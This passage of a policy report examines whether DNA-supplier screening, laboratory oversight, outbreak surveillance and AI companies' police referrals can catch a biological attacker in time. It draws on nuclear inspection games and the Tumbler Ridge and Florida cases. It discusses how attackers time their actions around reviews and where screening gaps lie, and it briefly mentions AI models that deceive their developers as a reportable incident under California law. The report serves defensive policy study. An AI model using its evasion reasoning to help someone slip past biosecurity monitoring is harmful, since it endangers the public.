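Speed also matters after the seller refuses an order, because the customer may still want to carry out an attack. In the earlier example, a ready attacker needed four more weeks and stopping them took two. That leaves two weeks for the seller's report to reach an investigator and for the investigator to recognise its importance.

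### Where screening is compulsory

In the United States, the requirement to use screened suppliers depends on federal funding. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a White House policy, issued on 5 November 2026, that will require anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. The same applies to benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the customer's own laboratory.

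To qualify, a supplier must check its customers and screen orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. Benchtop machines must block any job that verified software has not authorised. Buyers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect only in October 2027, and screening for privately funded customers remains voluntary.

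Suppliers must report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. An investigator who received a tip could therefore look up an order from years earlier, whereas Anthropic normally deletes conversations with its strongest models after 30 days. But NIST has not yet standardised how quickly suppliers must report. A regulator should ask for a deadline that starts when the order is placed, because one that starts when the supplier confirms its suspicion would not limit how long the review takes.

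The Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy considers the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubts that NIST will have enough money to do so much work so quickly, according to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*. NTI points out that a future administration could revise the policy, which requires a review only every four years. An estimate of preparation time can reasonably be relied on for only six months, so NIST will need to update its standards between reviews.

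Two bipartisan bills are before Congress, and NTI wants their sponsors to combine them into one law covering every supplier. It hopes Congress will pass the law early in the session that begins in January 2027, with binding rules due within a year. Even on that schedule, rules for the whole market might not arrive until 2028. Major American synthesis companies have endorsed such legislation because they now compete with firms that save money by skipping the checks. Scientists, security experts and former White House officials made a similar appeal in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026).

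The UK government published voluntary screening guidance for suppliers in October 2024. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025 as part of a Biotech Act, but the proposal will not be binding unless the European Parliament and the member states adopt it. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep access to the American market, even without an international agreement.

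*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 targets of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity organisation, which give some idea of how much protection to expect. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to identify sequences of concern correctly in realistic tests. If the second figure applies only to suppliers that screen, about 72% of all suppliers would both screen and pass the test. This is a share of companies rather than orders, so it could understate the protection if the largest suppliers are the most careful. Joshua and colleagues also want public information to leave a bad actor unsure which suppliers might let an order through. A regulator can support this goal by publishing the combined result and keeping each company's results confidential.

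### Licences, inspections and reviews of research

American laboratories need permission from the Federal Select Agent Program, run by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture, to hold the most dangerous organisms and toxins. They must register before they hold anything on the program's list, and officials must approve their safety and security plans. Britain's Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 requires laboratories to notify the Home Office before they keep or use listed pathogens and toxins. Like synthesis screening, these rules can stop someone before they obtain the material.

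Once a laboratory has the material, the authorities depend much more on its staff to notice a problem. The American programme's regulations require a laboratory that discovers a theft, loss or release to notify the authorities immediately and file a written report within seven days. For research with engineered genetic material, guidelines from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, allow 30 days to report significant problems but require immediate reports of some accidents.

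Like OpenAI's aim to ban users "immediately", these deadlines limit only the delay after discovery. If a laboratory checked its stocks every 90 days (an arbitrary interval), it might not notice a theft for almost three months. Even an immediate report would then be too late to stop an attacker who needed four weeks to prepare. Regulators should therefore also ask how often laboratories check their stocks and entry records.

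Entry records could be especially useful against insiders, who don't need to order anything. Before the 2001 anthrax attacks, a weekly review of these records might have prompted a colleague to ask Bruce Ivins about his after-hours visits. The review would also have flagged many scientists whose experiments needed attention at night, so the first response would have to be only a question.

Reviews of sensitive research can happen even earlier, before an experiment begins. In July 2026 the US government banned federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research, meaning certain work that makes a pathogen or toxin more harmful. According to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the policy was due to take effect in mid-November. A government board will review proposals that might fall under the ban, and lead scientists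 must keep assessing their own projects. The policy does not cover privately funded research for now, though officials plan to consider further rules.

A funding review is unlikely to catch a lone attacker, who would have no reason to apply for a grant. It is better suited to the kind of research Anthropic found, since two of Anthropic's five cases involved grant applications. Funders could have noticed the same warning signs before the work started. But if a government wanted the research for a weapon, its own funding agency would be very unlikely to report it.

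Stricter reviews can also hold back research that helps fight outbreaks. ASM, a professional society for microbiologists, objected that the July policy defines the prohibited categories too broadly and would make it harder to respond to infectious diseases. Its strategy chief, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that he would prefer investment in safe facilities and training.

Two other proposals would extend laboratory oversight. A draft policy in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would widen the agency's guidelines from engineered genetic material to all biological hazards, while reducing paperwork for low-risk work. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* recommends licensing sensitive laboratory equipment, with approval before purchase and a record of later transfers. Like synthesis screening, approval before purchase would have the advantage of making the buyer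 wait for a decision.

### After a release, the clock measures spread

Once an attacker has released a contagious agent, every delay allows more people to become infected. If the number of infections doubles at a steady rate, then

infections after a delay = infections at the start × 2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

Suppose ten people in a city of one million catch a disease, and the total number infected doubles every four days (all arbitrary figures). A monitoring system that can detect the disease once 0.1% of the city has caught it will have its first usable sample after about 27 days, when 1,000 people have been infected. A system that needs 1% will take about 40 days. If the laboratory takes a week to analyse the first sample from the 0.1% system, about 3,400 people will have been infected by the time the result is ready. If it takes one day, the number will be about 1,200.

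A slow laboratory can therefore cancel much of the benefit of a sensitive test. Whether an alarm is early enough also depends on how large an outbreak the health service can contain. If the city could trace and isolate the contacts of up to 2,000 infected people, an alarm at 1,000 infections would leave four days to act. An alarm at 3,400 would be too late for contact tracing to contain the outbreak, though other measures could still slow the spread.

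Some agents, such as anthrax, rarely if ever pass from one person to another. The number of people exposed then depends largely on the release itself, and monitoring has to detect the attack early enough to treat them before they become seriously ill. In 2001, the first diagnosis came 16 days after the first anthrax letters were postmarked, too late to protect the people those letters had exposed.

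Health agencies have several ways to detect an outbreak, and the published times for them start from different events. The Belfer Center's August 2026 study gives these figures for the United States and for international reporting:

| Method | Published time | What the figure assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Air sampling | 12 to 36 hours from capturing the agent to judging whether there is a threat | A nearby sampler captures it and the laboratory has a test for it |
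| Wastewater testing | 4 to 7 days before a surge in clinical cases | The laboratory has a test; the estimate comes from COVID-19 |
| Emergency department data | No fixed time; only after illness is widespread | Enough patients seek care for the increase to stand out |
| Notice to the World Health Organization (WHO) | Within 24 hours of a government's assessment | The government assesses the outbreak promptly and chooses to report it |

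Air sampling is the fastest of these checks, but only for attacks that release particular agents into the air. BioWatch, the American programme, began in 2003 and has about 600 collectors in more than 30 areas. Staff take the samples to laboratories, which test them for those agents. The programme played no part in detecting COVID-19, a new disease that spread from person to person.

Wastewater testing covers far more people at once, including those who have no symptoms or never see a doctor. If an outbreak doubles every four days, a lead of four to seven days means detecting it at about a third to a half of the size it would otherwise have reached. Part of the lead measured during COVID-19 may be due to slow clinical testing, so it could shrink if doctors diagnosed patients sooner. The estimate also does not apply to an unidentified disease, because the laboratory would not yet know what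 to test for.

Metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample, could fill that gap. It can reveal an unexpected organism without a test designed for it, but it costs much more than a targeted test. Sewage is also full of unfamiliar genetic material, so analysts need repeated samples from the same place to learn what is normal there. The Belfer Center expects that analysts will need AI to sort through so much data, but wants a person to review each alarm before anyone takes serious action.

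### What went wrong during COVID-19

The virus that causes COVID-19 had probably been circulating in Wuhan for weeks before Chinese authorities reported it to the WHO on 31 December 2019. By late January it was spreading within several American cities, weeks before health officials there acted. The Belfer Center traces the delay to three mistaken assumptions: that patients would reveal a new disease before it spread widely, that existing tests would be enough, and that other countries would give timely warning.

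The virus reached the United States at the height of the flu season. Emergency departments reported more patients with respiratory illness, but the increase looked like ordinary flu, and doctors did not routinely test to confirm it. Nobody recognised what the data meant, so the monitoring latency kept growing.

International reporting failed for a different reason. Governments must notify the WHO within 24 hours, but that period starts only after they have assessed the event, and the WHO cannot enforce the rule. A government that expects travel bans and economic losses has an incentive to delay the assessment.

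American laboratories could not test widely for the virus even after scientists had identified it. Chinese scientists had shared its genome by 10 January 2020, but contamination during manufacturing made the CDC's test unreliable. Until late February, regulators also barred other laboratories from using their own tests on patients without emergency authorisation. Testing remained extremely limited into early March.

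South Korea detected its first COVID-19 case on 20 January 2020, the same day as the United States. It had already set up a procedure for approving tests in an emergency, and within weeks its laboratories were running about 20,000 tests a day. The country contained its first outbreak without a national lockdown, although faster testing does not fully explain this, because South Korea also traced contacts and treated patients vigorously. Still, laboratories in both countries had the same technology, which suggests that regulators should consider who may use a test as well as how quickly it works.

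A procedural delay can also outweigh the few days gained from better sewage testing. At the arbitrary doubling time of four days, five weeks of unchecked spread would multiply an outbreak more than 400 times.

### Setting a deadline for outbreak detection

The Belfer Center found that the United States has no single set of requirements for biological monitoring. Agencies collect data from hospitals, laboratories, sewage and air samples, but no working system combines the data in real time. The Department of Homeland Security has had a centre to coordinate this work since 2007, but the Belfer Center considers it ineffective because it cannot make other agencies share their data.

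The Belfer Center's main recommendation comes close to a timeliness goal. The White House and Congress would set national requirements, including how much of the population monitoring should cover and the longest acceptable delay in detection relative to the first clinical cases. Every federally funded programme would have to report its performance. The Center leaves the government to decide the maximum delay.

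Measuring the delay from the first clinical cases is practical because investigators can often date those cases afterwards. But two diseases can spread very differently before anyone feels ill, so the same delay could mean a small cluster of one and a national outbreak of the other. It would be better to also set a limit on the share of people infected by the time of the alarm. Health agencies could estimate that share from past outbreaks and exercises, and state the doubling time they assumed.

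The Belfer Center proposes two sequencing targets for the next five years: next-day results for samples of priority pathogens at sites covering 80% of the US population, and metagenomic sequencing at every American wastewater site. The federal government spent about $500 million on wastewater monitoring between 2021 and 2024, but the programme covers only about 42% of the population and still relies mainly on tests for known pathogens. Reaching smaller towns would cost more per person because each site serves fewer people.

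Funding the system only during emergencies would leave it unprepared for the next one. The Belfer Center therefore proposes a dedicated trust fund and five- to ten-year contracts with private companies, which would build and run most of the system to government standards. It also recommends binding privacy rules, including a requirement to remove human genetic material from the analysis and a ban on using the data for law enforcement unless a statute explicitly allows it. Towns that see sewage testing as surveillance may refuse to take part, which would reduce coverage.

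An early alarm is also less useful if nobody considers that the outbreak might be deliberate. Officials in Oregon took about a year to learn that the Rajneeshees had caused the 1984 outbreak. The Belfer Center points out that public health staff train to recognise disease, not hostile intent, and rarely see secret intelligence. It recommends that the health department have a permanent team with security clearances to compare unusual outbreaks with what intelligence agencies know. Doctors should treat patients without waiting for that comparison, but investigators may need it quickly if the attacker could strike again.

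## From alarm to intervention

An early alarm prevents an attack only if someone can still act on it, but the IAEA's timeliness goals do not allow for response time. Two papers at a London conference in October 2005 explained why this omission matters.

### A warning that comes too late to use

Cochran objected that the IAEA's one-month goal for metal is longer than a state would need to make weapon components. Cochran also argued that a month is far too short for diplomats to make a government stop, and not even enough time for IAEA staff to write their report and the agency's board to take it to the UN Security Council.

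More frequent inspections would not give diplomats enough time, because even if inspectors noticed the loss on the day it happened, diplomats would have ten days at most. To give them longer, someone has to notice an earlier step. Cochran cites an Oak Ridge study of a small, hastily built plant for extracting plutonium from spent fuel. The plant could be running four to six months after construction began, and could produce enough plutonium for about two bombs roughly a week later. A government that learned of the construction would have months to respond, instead of the week or so it would have if it learned of the plant only at startup.

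Lyman (2005) argued in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* that terrorists make the problem harder because they are immune to political pressure and may evade capture for a long time after escaping with nuclear material. Lyman, a scientist at the American advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, therefore believed that timely warning had to be rethought for such groups. Because "the game may well be over" after a successful theft, he wanted security strict enough to deter attempts.

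Lyman also found that alarms could stay unresolved for years. By 1994, a Japanese fuel plant could not account for about 69 kg of plutonium, more than eight significant quantities. Much of it was probably powder stuck inside the equipment, but the IAEA could not rule out diversion without opening the equipment. The operator resisted until an outside group made the discrepancy public, then took more than two years to resolve it. More frequent inspections would not have helped, because the inspectors already knew about the discrepancy.

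Cochran's paper also supports two replies. The figures were only planning guidelines, so the agency never promised that every alarm would leave time for diplomacy. And the risk of exposure may deter a government even if nobody could recover the material afterwards.

The point about guidelines is a fair defense of the IAEA, but it doesn't help a regulator who needs to know whether anyone could stop an attack. Deterrence is the better reply, though it works only on people who have something to lose and believe an alarm will have consequences. Aum Shinrikyo dismantled its weapons facilities because it feared a raid, so the risk of discovery can influence even a violent group, but it probably has little effect on someone who expects to die in the attack.

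Cochran's objection is weaker for individuals and small groups than for states, because police can question or arrest a person within days without a Security Council vote. Lyman's objection is stronger for them, because pressure and penalties may not be enough and someone may have to intervene physically.

### Where the time goes

Response time has four parts:

response time = confirming the alarm + deciding to report + passing the case on + intervening

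Once a reviewer has judged an act suspicious, investigators try to confirm the suspicion by finding out who the person is and how far the preparation has gone. Deciding whether to report may involve lawyers and senior managers. Passing the case on includes finding the right authority and getting the evidence to someone who understands it. Intervening could mean a visit, a search or an arrest.

In the earlier supplier example, a ready attacker needed four weeks and stopping them took two. Suppose those two weeks consist of three days to confirm the alarm, two to decide, two to pass the case on and seven to intervene (also arbitrary figures). If the decision took nine days instead of two, the response would take three weeks, and the supplier would have one week to notice the attacker instead of two. Saving a week in deciding helps as much as saving a week in monitoring and is probably cheaper,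 since it may require only a clear rule and someone with the authority to apply it.

An AI company can suspend an account, and a DNA seller can hold an order, while investigators are still confirming the alarm. But a suspension can stop the company from seeing what the person is doing, and it may not keep them out for long. In one of Anthropic's cases, the operator was back within days.

A murder threat in Florida shows how quickly the later steps can happen. According to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese summary of *USA Today* reporting, a 25-year-old man told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, which gave two months of his messages to the county sheriff in May 2026. He was arrested about six days later, according to APPSO's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026). In August he pleaded guilty to three charges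 and received eight years' probation.

Neither account gives the date of the first threat or of OpenAI's report, so the Florida case doesn't show how long the earlier steps took. The case was also unusually easy to confirm, because the man had identified a victim and a date and the woman had kept many of his threatening messages. Evidence of a possible biological threat would rarely be so quick for an officer to check, and police would probably need a scientist to interpret it.

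### Who receives the alarm

Alarms about possible biological threats go to different places depending on who raises them. In the United States, federal guidance directs DNA sellers to contact the FBI, which has a coordinator for weapons of mass destruction in each field office. Laboratories report missing pathogens to the Federal Select Agent Program, and governments report outbreaks to the WHO. AI companies largely choose for themselves whom to alert. Anthropic shared its findings on the virus research with government authorities and other AI companies, while OpenAI's known referrals of violent threats went through the FBI.

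Cases that cross borders need an extra step. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. An alarm about a biological threat might follow the same route and be delayed at each agency.

American companies also have no general duty to report a dangerous user. As APPSO explains, the Stored Communications Act, the US law on the privacy of electronic messages, allows a platform to disclose a user's data in an emergency but does not require it to. OpenAI sets its own threshold and notifies police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

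The word "imminent" suits a threatened shooting better than a biological attack that may need weeks of preparation. A plan can be credible long before it is imminent, and an intervention would do the most good during those weeks. A company that waits until the danger is imminent loses the main advantage of noticing an attacker at the planning stage. A better test is how much preparation appears to remain and whether the authorities could still act if the company waited. Lawmakers might have to help, because a company's lawyers could doubt whether a plan that is weeks from completion counts as an emergency.

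### Legal deadlines mostly start after harm

Three recent sets of rules give AI developers deadlines for reporting incidents. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both apply to developers of the most capable models. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

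| Rules | Deadline for the first report | What the developer must report |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A critical safety incident |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours | A critical safety incident |
| EU code of practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | A serious incident involving its model |

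A suspicious user would not normally count as an incident under any of these rules. SB 53 treats expert-level help with biological weapons as a catastrophic risk, but the help becomes a critical safety incident only when harm results. The law's other categories of incident are injuries resulting from stolen or altered models or from loss of control over a model, and models that deceive their developers. New York amended its act to follow California's definitions closely. The EU code's deadlines likewise begin after harm or a security breach.

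Even California's 24-hour limit applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents. It would not cover someone who had spent weeks asking Claude or ChatGPT for help with a weapon but had not yet hurt anyone.

Extending these deadlines to suspicious users would not be enough. The ready attacker in the supplier example needed four weeks, so a report filed on the fifteenth day would leave officials less than half of that time to act. Even a 72-hour deadline would be slow for an attacker who was nearly finished. The rules are better suited to helping governments learn from failures.

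### What OpenAI knew before Tumbler Ridge

A school shooting in Canada shows how a case can stall between the alarm and the report. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The Government of British Columbia (2026) counts another 27 people wounded.

OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025, about eight months earlier. Its vice-president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), described the sequence in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system detected the account, and human reviewers considered whether it broke the company's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer the case to the police, because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning".

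The conversations described scenarios involving gun violence, according to CIPPIC, a Canadian legal clinic. *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (Owen and Hayes, 2026) adds that OpenAI's systems flagged the conversations several times and that employees debated a referral. The law firm Edelson cites a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen employees reviewed the account and some wanted to contact the police, but the company's leaders decided against it.

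Monitoring was therefore fast enough in this case. By the end of June 2025, more than seven months before the attack, OpenAI had detected the account, had a person review it, and banned it. The case went no further because OpenAI decided not to report it to the police. The ban did not keep the attacker off ChatGPT either. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who return, but the company discovered her second account only after her name became public, and then told the police.

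In September 2026 the province sued OpenAI in California, asserting that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*, 2026). A call to the RCMP, Canada's national police force, would have given officers months to act, but whether they could have prevented the shooting depends on what the messages contained and what the law allowed them to do. OpenAI is contesting an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents about the case (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order*, 2026). A coroner's inquest will examine the role of AI, how the attacker obtained weapons and whether state systems failed (JURIST, *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*, 2026).

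Under OpenAI's newer criteria, a user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before the company will call the police, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account if it found it today. She also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic checks of the thresholds in OpenAI's automated systems. Michigan Public (2026) reported that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April for not alerting the police.

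In her letter of 26 February, O'Leary dated the work on the new criteria to "several months" earlier, so it apparently began before the shooting, but the case stayed closed. A company that lowers its threshold should recheck the cases it decided under the old one. In March, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, told OpenAI to do this by reassessing every message it had flagged in the past year (Osman (2026), in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*).

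Canadian ministers also threatened to write the changes into law if OpenAI did not make them, according to The Logic. The lawyer Lee argues that British Columbia should require companies to report credible, specific threats, because it could pass such a law in a single session while its lawsuit will take years. Such a law would address the failure in this case more directly than the incident rules in California or New York. But it would have to be worded precisely, since a company penalized only for failing to report would have a strong incentive to report anything doubtful.

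### The price of reporting quickly

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to the police or other authorities, about two a day. It credits the referrals with disrupting violent plans. Rijo points out that the company did not say how many led to arrests, which countries received them or how the total compares with earlier quarters. Nobody outside the company can tell from this figure whether OpenAI now reports too much or too little.

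Mandatory reporting can produce a large number of reports. US law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material, and OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 such reports for the first half of 2026, about 700 a day. Some concern the same user or the same item, and an illegal image is usually easier to recognise than a violent plan. Still, a broad duty to report worrying conversations could easily overwhelm the police. According to The Standard's *Canada province preparing lawsuit against OpenAI over school shooting*, lawyers for the Tumbler Ridge families allege that OpenAI kept quiet because "reporting one case would mean reporting thousands". If they are right, OpenAI was trying to avoid the extra work when it should have assessed the danger.

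The child safety system copes partly because reports go first to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American non-profit. OpenAI explains that the center reviews the reports and sends them on to law enforcement. A similar office for biological threats could employ scientists who can tell a vaccine project from a dangerous one, which most police officers cannot. It could also combine a weak alarm from an AI company with another from a DNA seller. The extra step would take time, so companies should be able to send urgent cases to the office and the police at the same time.

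Fast referral also increases the risk of punishing innocent people. The Brazilian farmer spent 54 days in custody before he was released with an electronic tag, and his lawyer denies his guilt. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Lyman argued that safeguards should allow more false alarms, because people had come to accept stricter airport security. The comparison is weak for police referrals because a false alarm at an airport usually delays a traveller by a few minutes, while a scientist mistakenly suspected of bioterrorism could lose their job or their freedom, as Steven Hatfill's case showed.

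Police can also judge a case better if they see both sides of the conversation. In Florida they received the user's messages without ChatGPT's replies, and the farmer's lawyer says the same happened in the Brazilian case. From the user's messages alone, police may not be able to tell whether the user was writing fiction, or whether the model introduced the most alarming idea. When a company refers someone to the police, it should include the full relevant exchange but leave out unrelated conversations.

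Privacy matters for safety as well as for its own sake. APPSO warns that users who fear being reported may hide the thoughts for which they most need help. It compares the dilemma with *Tarasoff*, the California case which established that therapists must sometimes act to protect people their patients threaten. In biology, a researcher who fears a police visit might stop asking an AI model about laboratory safety, and an attacker might switch to an open-weight model that nobody monitors.

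Because of these costs, the first steps should be mild, but they should still be prompt. Within a day of recognising a suspicious project, a company could restrict the user's access to sensitive biological help and ask about the purpose of the work. If the concern remained credible, it could consult a specialist office without waiting for proof of an imminent attack. Police would become involved if the evidence was strong or the person appeared to have the skills and materials to finish soon. A regulator could set a time limit for each step and require a named person to record the company's reasons whenever it decides not to report.

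OpenAI has promised a public safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but has not said which figures it will contain. The most useful would be the dates when staff confirmed each alarm, decided to report it and passed it on, and the date when the authorities first acted. Police would have to supply that last date, and they should also tell the company when a referral was mistaken so that its reviewers can learn which suspicions were worth reporting.

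## Testing whether an arrangement is fast enough

A regulator can use estimates of preparation time, monitoring latency and response time to test whether the people watching for an attack could also stop it. Monitoring latency and response time together must be shorter than the preparation time that remains after the first observable act. A review may miss an attacker the first time and catch them the second, so it is usually more useful to estimate the probability that the response will come in time than to give a yes-or-no answer.

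### The same test in physical security

Engineers who protect nuclear sites from theft and sabotage use nearly the same test. *Physical Protection System Design* (Aragon, 2013), a presentation from Sandia National Laboratories, calls it the principle of timely detection. After the first detection, guards must be able to respond in less time than the intruder still needs to finish.

The critical detection point is the last place on the intruder's route where an alarm still leaves the guards enough time to prevent the theft. A later alarm may still help the police catch the thief. Aragon calls for timely detection on every route open to the intruder, so a site fails the test if detection comes too late on even one route.

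Aragon distinguishes three ways to fail: detection can come too late, the barriers can be too weak to delay the intruder, or the guards can be too slow. The distinction is useful in biology because each failure has a different remedy. More frequent reviews help with late detection, and quicker referrals help with a slow response. The closest equivalent to a barrier is a DNA seller's power to hold an order.

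Aragon measures response time from the first alarm, so it includes the time taken to judge whether the alarm is real. Monitoring latency, as defined for biology, already includes that time. A regulator who gets response times from a company's security staff should check which definition the staff use, or the regulator may count that time twice.

### When the attacker plans around the reviews

A thief or a cheating government can also choose when to act. An inspection game is a mathematical model of an inspector with limited resources and an opponent who plans around the inspections. In *Inspection Games over Time*, Avenhaus and Krieger (2020) describe two main versions. In a critical-time game, the inspector wins only by detecting the violation within a fixed period, an idea they trace to the IAEA's conversion times. In the other, which they call playing for time, the outcome depends on how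 long the violation goes undetected.

Preventing a biological attack is a critical-time problem, because an alarm that comes after the attack is too late to prevent it. Detecting an outbreak is more a matter of limiting delay, since each extra day adds infections.

In the second version, an inspector visits once during the year and checks again at the end, and each check finds any violation under way. If the violator has to fix a starting date in advance and both sides choose as well as they can, the violation goes undetected for 37% of the year on average, or about 4.4 months. If the violator can wait to see when the inspector comes, the average rises to six months, and the inspector gains nothing by keeping the date secret.

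AI companies have an advantage here over IAEA inspectors, who have to turn up in person. A user normally can't tell that a reviewer has just read their conversations, so they can't hold off until the review is over. The company loses some of this advantage if it publishes its review schedule or bans accounts in a batch after each review.

Surprise is worth much less when the inspector often misses the violation. Avenhaus and Krieger (2011), in *Unannounced Interim Inspections*, analyse a year with two inspections and a final check, in which the violator can decide after each inspection whether to start. Leaving false alarms aside, their solution gives

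average time to detection = one year ÷ (1 + 2 × detection probability)

With perfect inspections the average is 4 months, and with a 90% detection probability it is 4.3 months. At 20%, it is 8.6 months.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are arbitrary and are not estimates of real attackers or companies. An attacker starts preparing just after a review and leaves evidence from the first day. Reviews come every four weeks, and each has a 20% chance of detecting the attacker. The response takes just under ten weeks. The preparation times of 40, 30 and 20 weeks come from the earlier example of partial acceleration, in which AI sped up half of the work.

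If n reviews come early enough to leave time for the response, and each has a detection probability p, then

chance of detection in time = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Preparation time | Reviews | Response time | Useful reviews | Chance of detection in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 weeks | Every 4 weeks | 10 weeks | 7 | 79% |
| 30 weeks | Every 4 weeks | 10 weeks | 5 | 67% |
| 20 weeks | Every 4 weeks | 10 weeks | 2 | 36% |
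| 20 weeks | Every week | 10 weeks | 10 | 89% |
| 20 weeks | Every 4 weeks | 2 weeks | 4 | 59% |

Halving the preparation time from 40 weeks to 20 cuts the number of useful reviews from seven to two, because the response still takes ten weeks. The critical detection point in the 20-week case is week 10, so of the reviews in weeks 4, 8, 12 and 16, only the first two can lead to a successful response.

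All four of those reviews happen before an attack is possible, and together they have a 59% chance of detecting the attacker. The company could truthfully report that it detects 59% of attackers before they are ready, but it could stop only 36% of them, so a regulator should ask for the second figure.

Results like these can also change abruptly. In the 30-week case, the fifth review comes in week 20 and leaves just enough time for a ten-week response. If the response took a day longer, that review would come too late, and the chance would drop from 67% to 59%.

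An intervention that arrives in time can still fail. Aragon measures separately whether guards reach the intruder and whether they then stop the intruder. If one in five timely interventions failed, perhaps because a banned user opened another account, the 36% would fall to 29%.

The same percentages affect deterrence. *Timely inspection and deterrence* (2001) treats inspections as a deterrent if someone can expect to gain less by breaking the rules than by keeping them. In the simplest case, where complying brings neither gain nor loss, this means

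chance of escaping × gain < chance of being caught in time × loss

If an attacker has a 79% chance of being caught in time, a loss about a quarter as large as the gain is enough to deter them. At a 36% chance, the loss has to be about 1.8 times the gain. The calculation is of little use for attackers who don't care what happens to them.

### Why repeated reviews help less than they seem to

The table assumes that reviews are independent. But the same software and staff usually carry out every review, so if they miss an attacker in week 4, they will probably miss the same attacker in week 8.

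Suppose a company's reviewers recognise the signs of only half of all attackers, and each review has a 40% chance of spotting any attacker in that half. A single review still catches 20% of attackers on average. Seven reviews catch 49% in time, compared with 79% if the reviews were independent. In the 20-week case, weekly reviews catch 50% instead of 89%, and even hourly reviews could not catch more than half.

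The figure for the case with only two useful reviews falls only slightly, from 36% to 32%. Assuming independence therefore most overstates the performance of arrangements that repeat the same check many times, which are also the ones that look best in the table.

The table also gives each weekly review the same 20% chance of detection as a four-weekly review, although a reviewer who looks only at the latest week has a quarter of the evidence. If four weekly reviews together were only as good as one four-weekly review, each would have a 5.4% chance of detection, and ten of them would raise the total from 36% to just 43%. Cutting the response time to two weeks would then be better, because it raises the total to 59%. Before requiring more frequent reviews, a regulator should find out whether each review would still be as thorough.

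Adding a different kind of check helps more than repeating the same one. Aragon recommends that an intruder should have to defeat several varied devices in sequence, and that sensors should complement each other. A DNA seller sees different evidence from an AI company, so it is more likely to catch an attacker the company missed than a second review of the same conversations would be. Two AI companies that use similar classifiers would add much less protection.

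### Fifty thousand false alarms

The worked example also leaves out innocent users. Suppose ten of a million accounts belong to real attackers, and a check catches 90% of attackers but wrongly flags 5% of innocent users, the IAEA's usual ceiling for false alarms. The check would flag nine attackers and about 50,000 innocent users, so only about one alarm in 5,600 would be real.

If an alarm takes 15 minutes to review, 50,000 alarms take 12,500 hours. Ten reviewers working 35 hours a week would need about 36 weeks. In the 20-week case, a reviewer has to recognise the attacker within ten weeks to leave time for the response. By then the team would have read 28% of the alarms and, if they read them in random order, reached two or three of the nine attackers. This would reduce the probability of detecting an attacker in time from a nominal 90% to about 25%.

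The company would need 36 reviewers to finish within ten weeks. If it repeated the check every four weeks and flagged mostly new people, ten reviewers would fall behind by more than 44,000 alarms each time.

Reviewers would also miss some false alarms, which would lengthen the response. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026), a study of face recognition, untrained people caught about 80% of the software's false matches at its strictest setting. Judging a conversation is a different task, so the figure may not carry over. But if reviewers did equally well with 50,000 false alarms, they would pass on about 10,000 innocent users to the investigators who confirm alarms and decide whether to report them. Stricter settings in the study also produced fewer false matches, but the remaining ones were harder for people to spot. A company that tightens its software can't assume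 that its reviewers will stay as accurate.

In a 2011 study of nuclear inspections, however, Avenhaus and Krieger found that false alarms had little effect on the best inspection dates and that planners could ignore them, although clearing them up might cause practical problems. That is reasonable for one plant with two inspections a year, where a 5% false alarm rate means an average of one false alarm every ten years. With a million accounts to monitor, there are so many false alarms that clearing them up determines whether anyone can meet the deadline.

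Nuclear inspectors face the same difficulty when they monitor more often. Walker and Goldston (2017), in *Timely Verification at Large-Scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*, simulated the misuse of uranium enrichment plants and concluded that unattended instruments could detect it sooner, but only with very low false alarm rates. At a false alarm rate of 5% per check, monthly checks produce a false alarm about every 20 months, while hourly checks produce 438 a year.

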